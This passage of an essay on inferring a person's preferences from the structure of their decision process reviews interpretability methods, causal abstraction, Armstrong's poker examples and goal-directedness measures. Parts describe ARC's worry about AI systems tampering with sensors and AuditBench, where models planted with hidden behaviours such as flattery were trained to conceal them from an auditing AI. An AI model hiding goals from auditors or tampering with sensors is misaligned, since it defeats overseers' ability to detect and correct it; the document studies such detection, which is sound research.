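Another reader asked what would happen if no part of the agent corresponded to its preferences, because they might be a function of many internal quantities that only an onlooker calculates. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. If the reader is right about Ruth, no division of her decision process will isolate a module that contains her preferences, though a good division could still show which quantities the onlooker should use.

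### Grouping parts by their connections

The most direct way to divide a system is to look for groups of parts with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The input is a list of the parts and their connections, and the output is an assignment of each part to a group. A common score for such an assignment is *modularity*:

Q = Σ_g [ L_g / L − (d_g / 2L)² ]

L is the total number of connections, L_g is the number inside group g, and d_g is the number of connection ends attached to parts in g. The squared term is roughly the share of connections that would fall inside the group if the ends were joined at random. For example, six parts might form two triangles with a single connection between them, so that L is 7. Treating each triangle as a module gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Dividing the same parts into three connected pairs, one of which is made up of the two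 parts that link the triangles, gives about 0.08. A search for the highest score would select the triangles over the pairs, and it needs no information about what the parts do.

Testing how far this sort of analysis can go requires a system whose real organisation is already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors and the wiring between them, accurately enough for a simulation to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers know what every section of the chip is for, so Jonas and Kording could apply the standard methods of neuroscience to it and check the results against that knowledge.

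Jonas and Kording reported the results of a clustering algorithm, related to the density method, that grouped the transistors in one region of the chip by the pattern and distance of their connections. One cluster contained transistors that store information in step with the chip's clock, others contained mostly inverters, and another controlled when the registers (small stores for numbers in use) could exchange data with the rest of the chip. These patterns are real, but Jonas and Kording judged that they fell far short of an understanding of how the processor works. The clusters looked like different types of component, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

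Clustering can suggest where the modules are, but for Armstrong's purpose an observer also has to find out what passes between them. On his account, whether anchoring looks like an error or a preference depends on whether the random number enters through Sim or through Emo. The two cases differ by only one connection, which would hardly change a density score and would probably leave the modules unchanged.

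### Removing a part, or replacing what it holds

One way to find out what a part does is to interfere with it and watch what changes. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of the three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games.

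Some of these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need at that moment and another did not. Calling them the *Donkey Kong* transistors would therefore misinterpret a real causal effect. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The same caution applies to people. To make an offer on a keyboard, Ruth has to see it, remember other keyboards and speak. An injury that stopped her speaking would also stop her naming a price, but it would not show that her speech centre stores the value of keyboards.

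Methods that only record activity also had mixed results on the chip. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly related to brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the activity into a few signals recovered the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing. Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too quickly from a processor to a brain, and they simulated only the start-up of three games. Still, the chip is far smaller than a brain and works without random variation, and they had unlimited access to it.

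Trained neural networks allow similar access, and researchers who study them mostly replace activity instead of destroying parts. A network of this kind passes numbers, called activations, through successive layers of simple units, called neurons. In activation patching, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it, the researcher runs the network three times:

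1. On the original input, saving all the activations.
2. On an altered input that lacks the information of interest.
3. On one of the two inputs again, after overwriting one component's activation with the value it had in the other run.

A component is necessary if putting its altered value into the original run spoils the answer, and sufficient if putting its original value into the altered run restores the answer. Repeating this test for many components and connections yields a *circuit*, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself.

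The result of an intervention can depend on the values written into the component. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the answer. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them had removed something the model always relies on, and there was no sign that they stored facts such as Paris being the capital of France.

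Yavuz then studied riddles that a model has to solve in two steps. His example came from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. To answer a riddle about *The Lion King*, the model first has to identify the main character, Simba, and then use that to reach the answer, Scar. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large model, its answer changed from Scar to Simba. In three smaller models, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simple question "Who is the main character?" into the riddle. This made the models favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 such riddles, while overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

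Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Reversing the model's preference seldom required all twelve neurons. For *The Lion King*, four were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common each reversed the preference, so someone who found only one could have concluded that it was the module responsible. Such pairs were more common when the model had low confidence in its answer, though Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

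Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale, but did not conclude that every way of dividing a model is equally valid. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later meets A B C again, and has to produce D. An automated search deleted the connections that mattered least and kept the rest as the circuit. They varied how common the words were and repeated the search, extracting 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, as though the models had a separate mechanism for each, but repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. A circuit found with one set of words also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

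As a check, they trained six small networks on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. Two diagrams can therefore differ even when the computation is the same, and a sensible response is to keep only the connections that most searches find. If one search routed the random number into Sim and another routed it into Emo, the first explanation to consider would be an error in the search.

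Some sources of error lie outside any single experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of this research, lists three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour, the patch does not switch on normally dormant routes, and the measured output reflects the property the researcher cares about. The last assumption is a strong one when that property is what somebody wants.

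### Looking for a given algorithm in the parts

One can also begin with a hypothesis about the algorithm and look for the parts that carry it out, rather than begin with the parts and ask what they do. This approach is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*. A simple algorithm is an abstraction of a complicated system if one can translate the system's states into the algorithm's so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the system.

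Suppose that a network has learned to name Ruth's prices, and we suspect that it first computes the object's value V and then adds the influence of the number, as in Armstrong's formula ¾V + ¼n. Her value for the keyboard was $30, so with the number 90 she offers $45. Suppose further that she values the trackball at $10. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a group of neurons that might hold V.
2. Run the network on the trackball and record the activations of that group.
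3. Run it on the keyboard with the number 90, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is now ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 90 = $30.

The test can be repeated with many pairs of objects and numbers. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree. The method takes a candidate algorithm and a network and returns this accuracy and a location in the network for each of the algorithm's variables.

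A variable rarely corresponds to a distinct set of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy. An *alignment map* reversibly re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and the researcher swaps those coordinates instead of neurons. Distributed alignment search adjusts the map by trial and error until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

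*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match between the two levels under corresponding interventions does not locate each high-level variable in the low-level system. For that, every variable must also have its own separate block of parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the definition of abstraction is all or nothing, which makes it hard to compare explanations of a network that are only partly right. Every available explanation of human decisions is likely to be only partly right.

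### How many explanations fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that pass these tests in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

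When they started from the parts, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, or 45,543 in total. When they started from the algorithm, they tried only two candidates and found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network, including some for each candidate. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they involve different steps or place the same steps in different parts of the network.

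As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy systems, and nobody can run a complete search on a large network. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

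Armstrong's confidence in simplicity does not help much here. He considered how to infer a mechanism from behaviour, whereas Méloux and colleagues knew every connection in the network and still could not determine which smaller algorithm it was running. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

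They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If we only want to predict and control the network, several explanations may work equally well. That would be good enough for the shop that predicts Ruth's offers, but it is less satisfactory for Armstrong's argument, which depends on which module the random number enters.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any neural network that solves it, under the version of causal abstraction that researchers generally use. The theorem requires that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can be set to produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that these conditions are reasonable for modern networks.

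Roughly, the proof works because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations in each layer. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that pattern, work out what the algorithm would do after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map then does the computing that we wanted to attribute to the network. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem uses much the same trick, with the planner in place of the map.

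Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they can be found in practice, since an existence proof might not matter otherwise. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They then tried to match the models to a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match was 100 per cent accurate on new sentences, even for untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

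Flexible maps also made it harder to tell where in a network a computation happened. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, recovered the intermediate results easily from the early layers and much less easily from the third. An observer who relied on linear maps would have concluded that the computation happened early. A non-linear map recovered the results almost perfectly from every layer, so it gave no grounds for that conclusion.

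Philosophers know a version of this problem. LukasM (2019), in *Algorithmic Similarity*, wanted a theory of when two programs run the same algorithm, but raised the objection that no such theory is possible because almost anything can be made to match anything. A bucket of water has so many states that, if they were grouped suitably, its changes could mirror the steps of any finite system, including a human brain. Vanessa Kosoy suggested in reply that two programs share an algorithm only if a simple procedure can translate the intermediate states of one into those of the other, with much less work than running the computation from the beginning. The bucket fails this test because translating its states would require doing the whole computation.

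One such limit is to allow only linear maps, which makes a match somewhat more informative. In the name-order task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes do not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm, and reports that some neuroscientists find even arbitrary linear maps too permissive. *Parasite Features* (2026) supports their concern. Its experiments found linear maps that combined causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researchers were looking for. For example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

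The choice of map is therefore another assumption an observer has to make. Unlike a normative assumption, it concerns how a mechanism works, and evidence can count against it. If a search finds Ruth's valuation module in a network with random weights, we know that the map was too flexible, whatever normative assumptions we make.

### When two routes lead to the same output

Even if we had the right description of a mechanism with two routes to the same act, we would still want to know which route produced a particular act, for instance whether Ruth ate this slice of cake because she wanted it or because it was within reach. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers whether it is always feasible to tell. ARC worries about AI systems that predict good-looking sensor readings, which can arise because things are going well or because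 somebody has tampered with the sensors.

Its best example of a hard case is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a at random, computes aⁿ, divides the result by n and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do the rare Carmichael numbers, which are not prime. For instance, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a, because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. A person could follow every multiplication in the test without learning whether n passed because it was prime or because it was a Carmichael number.

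Better tests can tell the two apart, so the example does not prove that some mechanisms are impossible to distinguish. The post's author knew of no case that proved it. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before they had better ones, and the Fermat test does not show how to build a stronger test. The author guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance of a general theorem strong enough for ARC's purpose.

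### Networks that reproduce human errors

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, so some researchers build a substitute and study that. They commonly train a recurrent neural network, whose activity at one moment feeds into the next, to perform a psychological task, and then compare its workings with the brain's. A network trained only to do well at the task need not contain whatever makes people do badly, so researchers have had to adjust the design or the training goal by hand until the network behaved more like a person.

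Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, instead trained networks directly on behaviour to reproduce the characteristic errors that humans and animals make in a cognitive task. The networks' internal activity matched qualitative features that other researchers had already reported in recordings from macaques. This match in mechanism is encouraging because the networks had learned from behaviour.

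However, agreement on qualitative features is limited evidence about any one mechanism, because many different networks may make the same errors, just as many circuits compute XOR. The approach also benefits from the laboratory setting, where the experimenter decides what counts as a correct response, so there is no dispute about which responses are errors. A network that reproduced everything Ruth does at parties would also reproduce her eating the cake, and nothing in its training data would label that choice an error.

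### Searching for a behaviour that somebody planted

Language models allow a more direct test of whether internal access helps, because researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or favouring a particular country. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from fictional documents that described it. Further training then made all of them less likely to disclose it when asked.

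The investigator, an AI system called Claude Haiku 4.5, could converse with each model and make ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of the guesses was right, and repeated each investigation 16 times. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using conversation alone. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time. Some tools only changed how it prompted the model, while others read or altered the model's activations.

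The best results came from a tool that needed no internal access. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 per cent. Five tools that worked on the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but they made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

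These figures are weaker evidence for using black-box methods on Armstrong's problem than they might seem. A hidden behaviour is part of the model's policy, so enough well-chosen conversations would eventually expose it. But by Theorem 1, even complete knowledge of an agent's policy would not reveal what the agent wants.

The results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour when tested alone but did not help the investigator find it. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. At other times it could not separate the useful output from the noise, or it had the relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis.

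## Deciding what each module means

Even if one of these methods produced a complete and correct diagram of a person's decision process, the diagram would not show which module holds the person's preferences. Somebody has to label the modules, and Armstrong illustrated the difficulty with a poker player called Alice.

### Alice's poker hand

Alice and Bob are the last two players in a round of Texas hold'em, where each player combines two private cards with five that everyone can see. Alice has four tens. Bob can beat her only if his two private cards are the exact two that give him a straight flush, but he has been playing with great confidence and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she must either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand).

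She can judge her chances in two ways. She can assume Bob's cards are random, in which case she will win 989 times out of 990, because the seven cards she sees leave 45 others and 990 possible pairs. Or she can take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. She might want money, or she might want Bob. She thinks he will be more receptive to her advances later in the evening if he has beaten her, so if she wants him, she wants to lose as much as possible on this hand.

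Alice will call if she wants money and expects to win, or if she wants to lose and expects to lose. She will fold if she wants money but expects to lose, or if she wants to lose but expects to win. Seeing her call therefore rules out two of the four combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't rule out any single belief or desire.

Asking her may not help, because people have good reasons to hide both their poker strategy and whom they are attracted to. Her earlier hands don't settle the question either, since if she wants Bob, she may have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent.

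In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that the truth would probably come out eventually. We could watch how Alice responds when Bob flirts, find out what she tells her closest friends, or see what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that we can interpret these clues only because we share a detailed model of how people work. We mostly agree, for example, on when somebody is angry, and that drink impairs judgement. Without that model, Alice could want Bob but act in every situation exactly as someone who wanted money would. She would not seem human to us, but we could not rule out this possibility from her behaviour.

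### Two heuristics and an inequality

Armstrong then looked inside Alice by writing her decision as a short program. It computes a number P from two heuristics, h₁ and h₂, and calls if P is greater than 0.5:

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

The first heuristic, h₁, takes Alice's cards and the cards on the table and returns her chance of beating a random hand. The second, h₂, estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour, so it falls when he looks confident. (Armstrong at one point says it rises, but then the program would not behave as he describes.) The weight a, from 0 to 1, determines how much she relies on each. A variant of the program reverses the inequality, so Alice calls if P is less than 0.5.

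With four tens, h₁ is about 0.999. Suppose Bob's confidence lowers h₂ to 0.2. The table gives the result for four settings of the program, with two interpretations of each.

| Alice calls if | a | P | Action | If h₂ is her chance of winning | If h₂ is her chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P > 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Call | Expects to win and wants to win | The same |
| P < 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Call | Expects to lose and wants to lose | Expects to win and wants to win |
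| P < 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Fold | Expects to win and wants to lose | The same |
| P > 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Fold | Expects to lose and wants to keep her money | Expects to win and wants to lose |

If we trust the name "chance of winning", we can tell Alice's goal from the code, which we couldn't do from her behaviour. Two programs call, one to win money and the other to lose to Bob. This is why Armstrong thinks we can avoid Theorem 1 by dropping algorithmic equivalence and looking inside the algorithm.

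But the code contains no such guarantee about h₂, which is only a number that falls when Bob looks confident. Alice may think Bob is a bluffer who looks confident when his cards are poor. In that case, h₂ is low when she expects to win, so it represents her estimated chance of losing. On this interpretation, the same program that seemed to call in order to lose is calling in order to win. The meaning of h₁ is less open to argument because it rises with the strength of her cards.

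Armstrong suggests two kinds of evidence that would help interpret h₂. The first is how it learns. Suppose Bob looks confident and then turns over a strong hand. If h₂ gives a lower number the next time he looks confident, it is behaving like an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, and if it gives a higher number, like an estimate of Bob's. The second is its other inputs. If h₂ also receives Alice's cards and rises when they are better, it can hardly be an estimate of her chance of losing.

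A third clue appears when a is between 0 and 1. If h₂ is Alice's chance of losing, the program adds a chance of winning to a chance of losing and compares the total with a half, which makes no sense. However, this counts against that interpretation of h₂ only if we assume that her program makes sense.

Armstrong disagrees with the old argument that one can never derive the meaning of an algorithm's symbols from their formal relations to each other. He thinks only a few interpretations will be plausible if the internal structure is rich enough and the agent deals well with the real world. For example, he argues that a neuron has at least something to do with dogs if it responds to photographs of them, including ones very different from any in its training data.

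### A bad model of Bob

Evidence from learning is useful only if learning makes a module better at its job. Armstrong's second example drops that assumption. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate pick the right word from those on the table. Suppose "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice" are left, and Bob says "Aquatic" because he wants Alice to pick "Dolphin".

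Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words with each other, and it picks the word closest to his clue. But her map places "New York", a coastal city, closest to "Aquatic", so she picks that. The map gets worse with experience because each correction moves it further from Bob's real associations.

She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob. But judging by how the map learns, "the opposite of Bob's word map" would be a better name for it, and if Alice consults such a map, she may be losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks the module's connections could outweigh this evidence. Suppose the map belongs to a larger module that Alice uses whenever she thinks about what Bob will do, that becomes active whenever she sees him, and that is closely linked to her experience of him. Suppose also that the map clearly works as a word map in other contexts. Then it is reasonable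 to conclude that she has a bad model of Bob and is trying to win but failing.

Armstrong's procedure depends on this kind of judgement, because a module can make errors only if it has a job it might do badly. Ruth's Sim module could return absurd prices for keyboards and still be the module that compares keyboards, as long as it retrieves memories of similar objects on other occasions. If its job were to return whatever it returns, the random number on Ruth's card could never count as distorting its output. But Armstrong gives no rule for how many good connections make up for how much inaccuracy, and he says only that we "might" be able to draw this conclusion about Alice.

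### Labels that swap and labels that spread

The poker program has only one doubtful label, but in *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers a diagram in which every label is in doubt. Observations feed a module called "beliefs" and another called "preferences", and both feed an "action selector". If we erased the three names, we would have to try to restore them using only the arrows.

The labels "beliefs" and "preferences" are interchangeable because both modules receive observations and feed the action selector. Removing the arrow from observations to preferences would break this symmetry. That might be right for an ideal agent, since new observations should not change what it ultimately wants. Armstrong keeps the arrow because people are not ideal agents, and he doesn't want the method to fail if one stray neuron runs in the wrong direction or two modules share the same memory.

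One can also move the boundaries between modules, because the diagram doesn't specify how large each module is. "Beliefs" and "preferences" can shrink until they only pass information along, while "action selector" absorbs the rest of the agent. The arrows still run in the right directions. The result is almost exactly the indifferent pair, in which the planner does everything and the reward function is empty. If "preferences" absorbs the agent instead and leaves only a small action selector, the result corresponds to one of the greedy pairs.

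Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the original labels and the swapped ones, because both descriptions are equally long. Choosing the simpler description also tends to favour an absorbing division over a sensible one. A description of a sensible division of Ruth's brain has to specify which neurons belong to her beliefs, which to her preferences and which to the machinery that acts on them. A description of an absorbing division only has to identify a couple of wires and assign everything else to one module.

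Here we already have the program, and the labels are an additional description of it, so leaving out the boundaries between modules is simpler than including them. This is true even if, as the reader who defended simplicity with the example of hockey teams replied, the boundaries take very little to describe.

### What a preference is like

Armstrong's remedy is to make the concepts of belief and preference so rich that only the right modules fit them. He suggests, for example, that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should alter the preference module less, or at least later, than it alters the belief module.

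This would rule out the swap for Ruth. The part of her brain that represents whether there is cake on the table changes whenever she enters a room, but the part that makes her like cake may stay the same for years. It would also rule out treating a bare wire as her preferences, because its signal changes with every observation.

Speed of change alone, however, is a poor guide. Ruth has believed for decades that Paris is the capital of France, while her appetite for cake disappears after the second slice. An absorbing division could also pass the test if the part labelled as her preferences were a small part of the brain that hardly ever changes and hardly affects anything. To exclude such a division, we would have to add the requirement that preferences influence a wide range of choices.

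Armstrong expects to add many such assumptions for human beings, such as that sudden changes in preference accompany large personal crises, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that a particular piece of behaviour shows a bias. People have to supply these in some form, because observation gives an algorithm at most an unlabelled diagram. A few may be enough for the algorithm to sort the rest of the brain into plausible modules, but beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even a large number of examples won't separate them.

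People already make similar assumptions about each other, so Armstrong proposes extracting them from human brains instead of working them out from first principles. Anyone who had these assumptions could apply them to Ruth, Alice or anybody else, whereas learning Ruth's values would reveal nothing about Alice's. A reader objected that the way people interpret each other is just as hard to identify in a brain as what they want. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier but did not think either task was impossible.

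When pressed for a definition, Armstrong described what he calls a *proto-preference*. A person forms one by building a partial model of a real or imagined situation and marking some actions or outcomes in it as better than others. The proto-preference is the model together with the marks. Ruth has one if, in the supermarket, she imagines the evening with and without cake and marks the evening without it as better. Armstrong makes the normative assumption that these marks are her actual preferences once somebody has combined them and resolved their conflicts.

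This is more specific than "a module that changes slowly". The reader welcomed it but pointed out that an observer still has to decide which models and marks belong to the person. Suppose Ruth is choosing a present for a friend who loves marzipan. She imagines him opening the box, and her brain marks marzipan as "good". That mark belongs to her model of him, and she may hate marzipan herself.

The reader also asked whether reflexes express values. Armstrong does not think they do, although he would count a person's attitude towards her own reflexes. If Ruth reaches for the party cake by reflex, his view of reflexes is enough to exclude the cake from her values before anyone has looked at her brain. The reader expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could find such models in a brain even in ten years, and Armstrong conceded that he might have been "a bit glib" about neuroscience.

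A brain might at least contain proto-preferences. The reader who thought preferences might be a function that only onlookers calculate raised a more basic doubt, because there would then be no module to label. He also noticed that one can always add an idle module, like the one for Ruth's favourite colour, that calculates such a function and discards the result. Finding a module that computes an agent's preferences would therefore not prove that the agent acts on them. Nor would failing to find one prove that the agent has no preferences. Armstrong thought that preferences might still turn out to be a natural way of interpreting an agent after enough work on the definition.

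### Scoring the whole program

If preferences have no location, it may be better to interpret the agent as a whole. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes between asking which goal a system is optimising and asking to what extent it can be seen as optimising a goal. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a measure that bears on both questions. It compares how well an agent's policy serves a given goal with how well random policies serve it. A version in *Finding Goals in the World Model* leaves out much of the technical machinery. With logarithms in base 2, it is

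g(U) = −log₂ Pr[ E U(π′) ≥ E U(π) ]

Here π is the agent's policy and π′ is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. U is a *utility function*, which assigns a value to a whole course of events, and E is the average over the ways the world might be. g is 1 if half of random policies do at least as well as the agent, and about 10 if one in a thousand does.

Suppose Ruth is offered cake 20 times, declines it 15 times and eats it 5 times, and that a random policy tosses a fair coin each time. The table applies the measure to the five interpretations of her behaviour from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, with one point for each time she does what U rewards.

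| What U rewards | Ruth's points | Random policies that do at least as well | g(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining cake | 15 | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Eating cake | 5 | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Doing exactly what she did | 20 | About 1 in a million | 20 |
| Doing the opposite of what she did | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The measure gives no credit to a Ruth who wants nothing or who hates everything she does. But it gives the highest score to the greedy interpretation, on which she wanted to do exactly what she did. To prevent this, *Finding Goals in the World Model* also penalises complicated utility functions:

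P(U) ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U))

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. The greedy utility function leads "declining cake" by 14.4 bits. If Ruth's five lapses follow no pattern, specifying how many there were and when they happened takes about 18 bits, which is more than the lead. The simpler function, "declining cake", therefore wins, and the lapses count as errors. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts this result in general, on the grounds that a lower g will explain a person's irrationality better than a list of odd exceptions in her utility function.

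The prediction is less convincing when the errors follow a pattern. If all five lapses happened at parties, then "declining cake, except at parties" describes her behaviour perfectly. In a language that already has a word for parties, the exception might take only ten bits, so the party cake would count as something she wants. More data would make this worse, because with 200 occasions in the same proportions, the lead grows to about 159 bits while the exception stays the same length. Her frequent lapses also counted as preferences under noisy rationality.

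*Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests reducing the probability of utility functions that make Ruth look too successful, because people are intelligent but not perfect. But somebody would have to decide how often Ruth errs before inferring what she wants.

The simplified version takes as input an AI's best estimate of the person's policy, including what she would do in hypothetical situations. It assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want and that what they want is fairly simple. Its inventors recognise that people may score badly on the utility functions they would endorse. They also worry that a search for things that score highly might find chess programs, evolution or thermometers before people, so another program would first have to identify the right person.

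Kosoy and Appel give the full version in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. It takes a program, a baseline distribution over policies, a set of beliefs about physics and mathematics, and a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed). It includes a procedure for working out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical facts would have differed had its output differed.

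This theory also limits which preferences an agent can have. For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death must be the worst possible outcome, and making more copies of the agent can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs", since people can apparently imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest several explanations, including that humans are imperfect examples of the theory's agents and that something is wrong with the theory.

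In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy accepts that every policy has a greedy utility function but, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, maintains that one can still infer an agent's utility function from behaviour alone. Judging by the table, both sides have a point. A utility function that copies a complicated policy is itself complicated, so penalising its length can eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs, however, add the planner's complexity to the reward function's, and they allow planners that work against the reward. Such planners get no credit under Kosoy's measure. The assumption that people do better than chance by their own standards is reasonable, but it is a normative one.

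### Interpreting a brain charitably

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI uses much more information about the brain. As *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The result is a definition of what people value, written as computer code, not a procedure anybody could carry out.

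Ku first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain is running. A candidate has to have states that represent beliefs and preferences, together with a translation from brain states into those states. Translating a brain state and then running the algorithm must lead to the same decision as letting the brain run and then translating. This is close to the requirement of causal abstraction, and many algorithms may satisfy it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists four criteria for choosing among them:

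- The algorithm should give a much shorter description of how the brain's states cause one another.
- Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability.
- It should be good at choosing means to its ends.
- It should explain as much of the brain as possible.

The second and third criteria are a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should treat a person as being as rational as the facts allow. They would count against readings in which Alice adds her chance of winning to her chance of losing, or Ruth always does what she hates.

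Charity is less helpful with the party cake. If Ruth wants cake at parties and eats it, she is better at choosing means to her ends than if she wants to stay slim and keeps failing. The third criterion therefore favours the first interpretation, which is wrong if her friends are right about the diet. Ku's proposal has a second stage that might correct this. It considers the values Ruth would arrive at if she made better decisions by her own higher-order standards, meaning her standards for what to value and how to decide. It simulates many ways she might develop and combines the resulting values. Futures that satisfy her standards get more weight, and those in which her values change for unrelated reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association, get less.

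A commenter asked how Ku would tell such a distortion from a value, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Applying this rule requires already having found those standards in the brain, using the first stage's charitable search. If that search misidentified a habit of Ruth's as one of her standards, the second stage would build on the mistake.

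### Connections to the outside world

Ku looks for the decision algorithm in the brain. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a reader doubted that the inside of a system is enough, and gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. If the switch closes in the cold, the thermostat keeps the room warm when it is wired to a heater, but makes a cold room colder when it is wired to an air conditioner. Examining the spring would not reveal which of these happens.

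Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A brain can refer to things outside it if its reasoning is best explained by attributing thoughts such as "the cause of this sensation" to it. The reader accepted this, but asked who the explanation had to be best for. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle in Ruth's brain would predict her perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. The reader would want to instruct such a being to interpret him by his own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire, and those standards would be another input.

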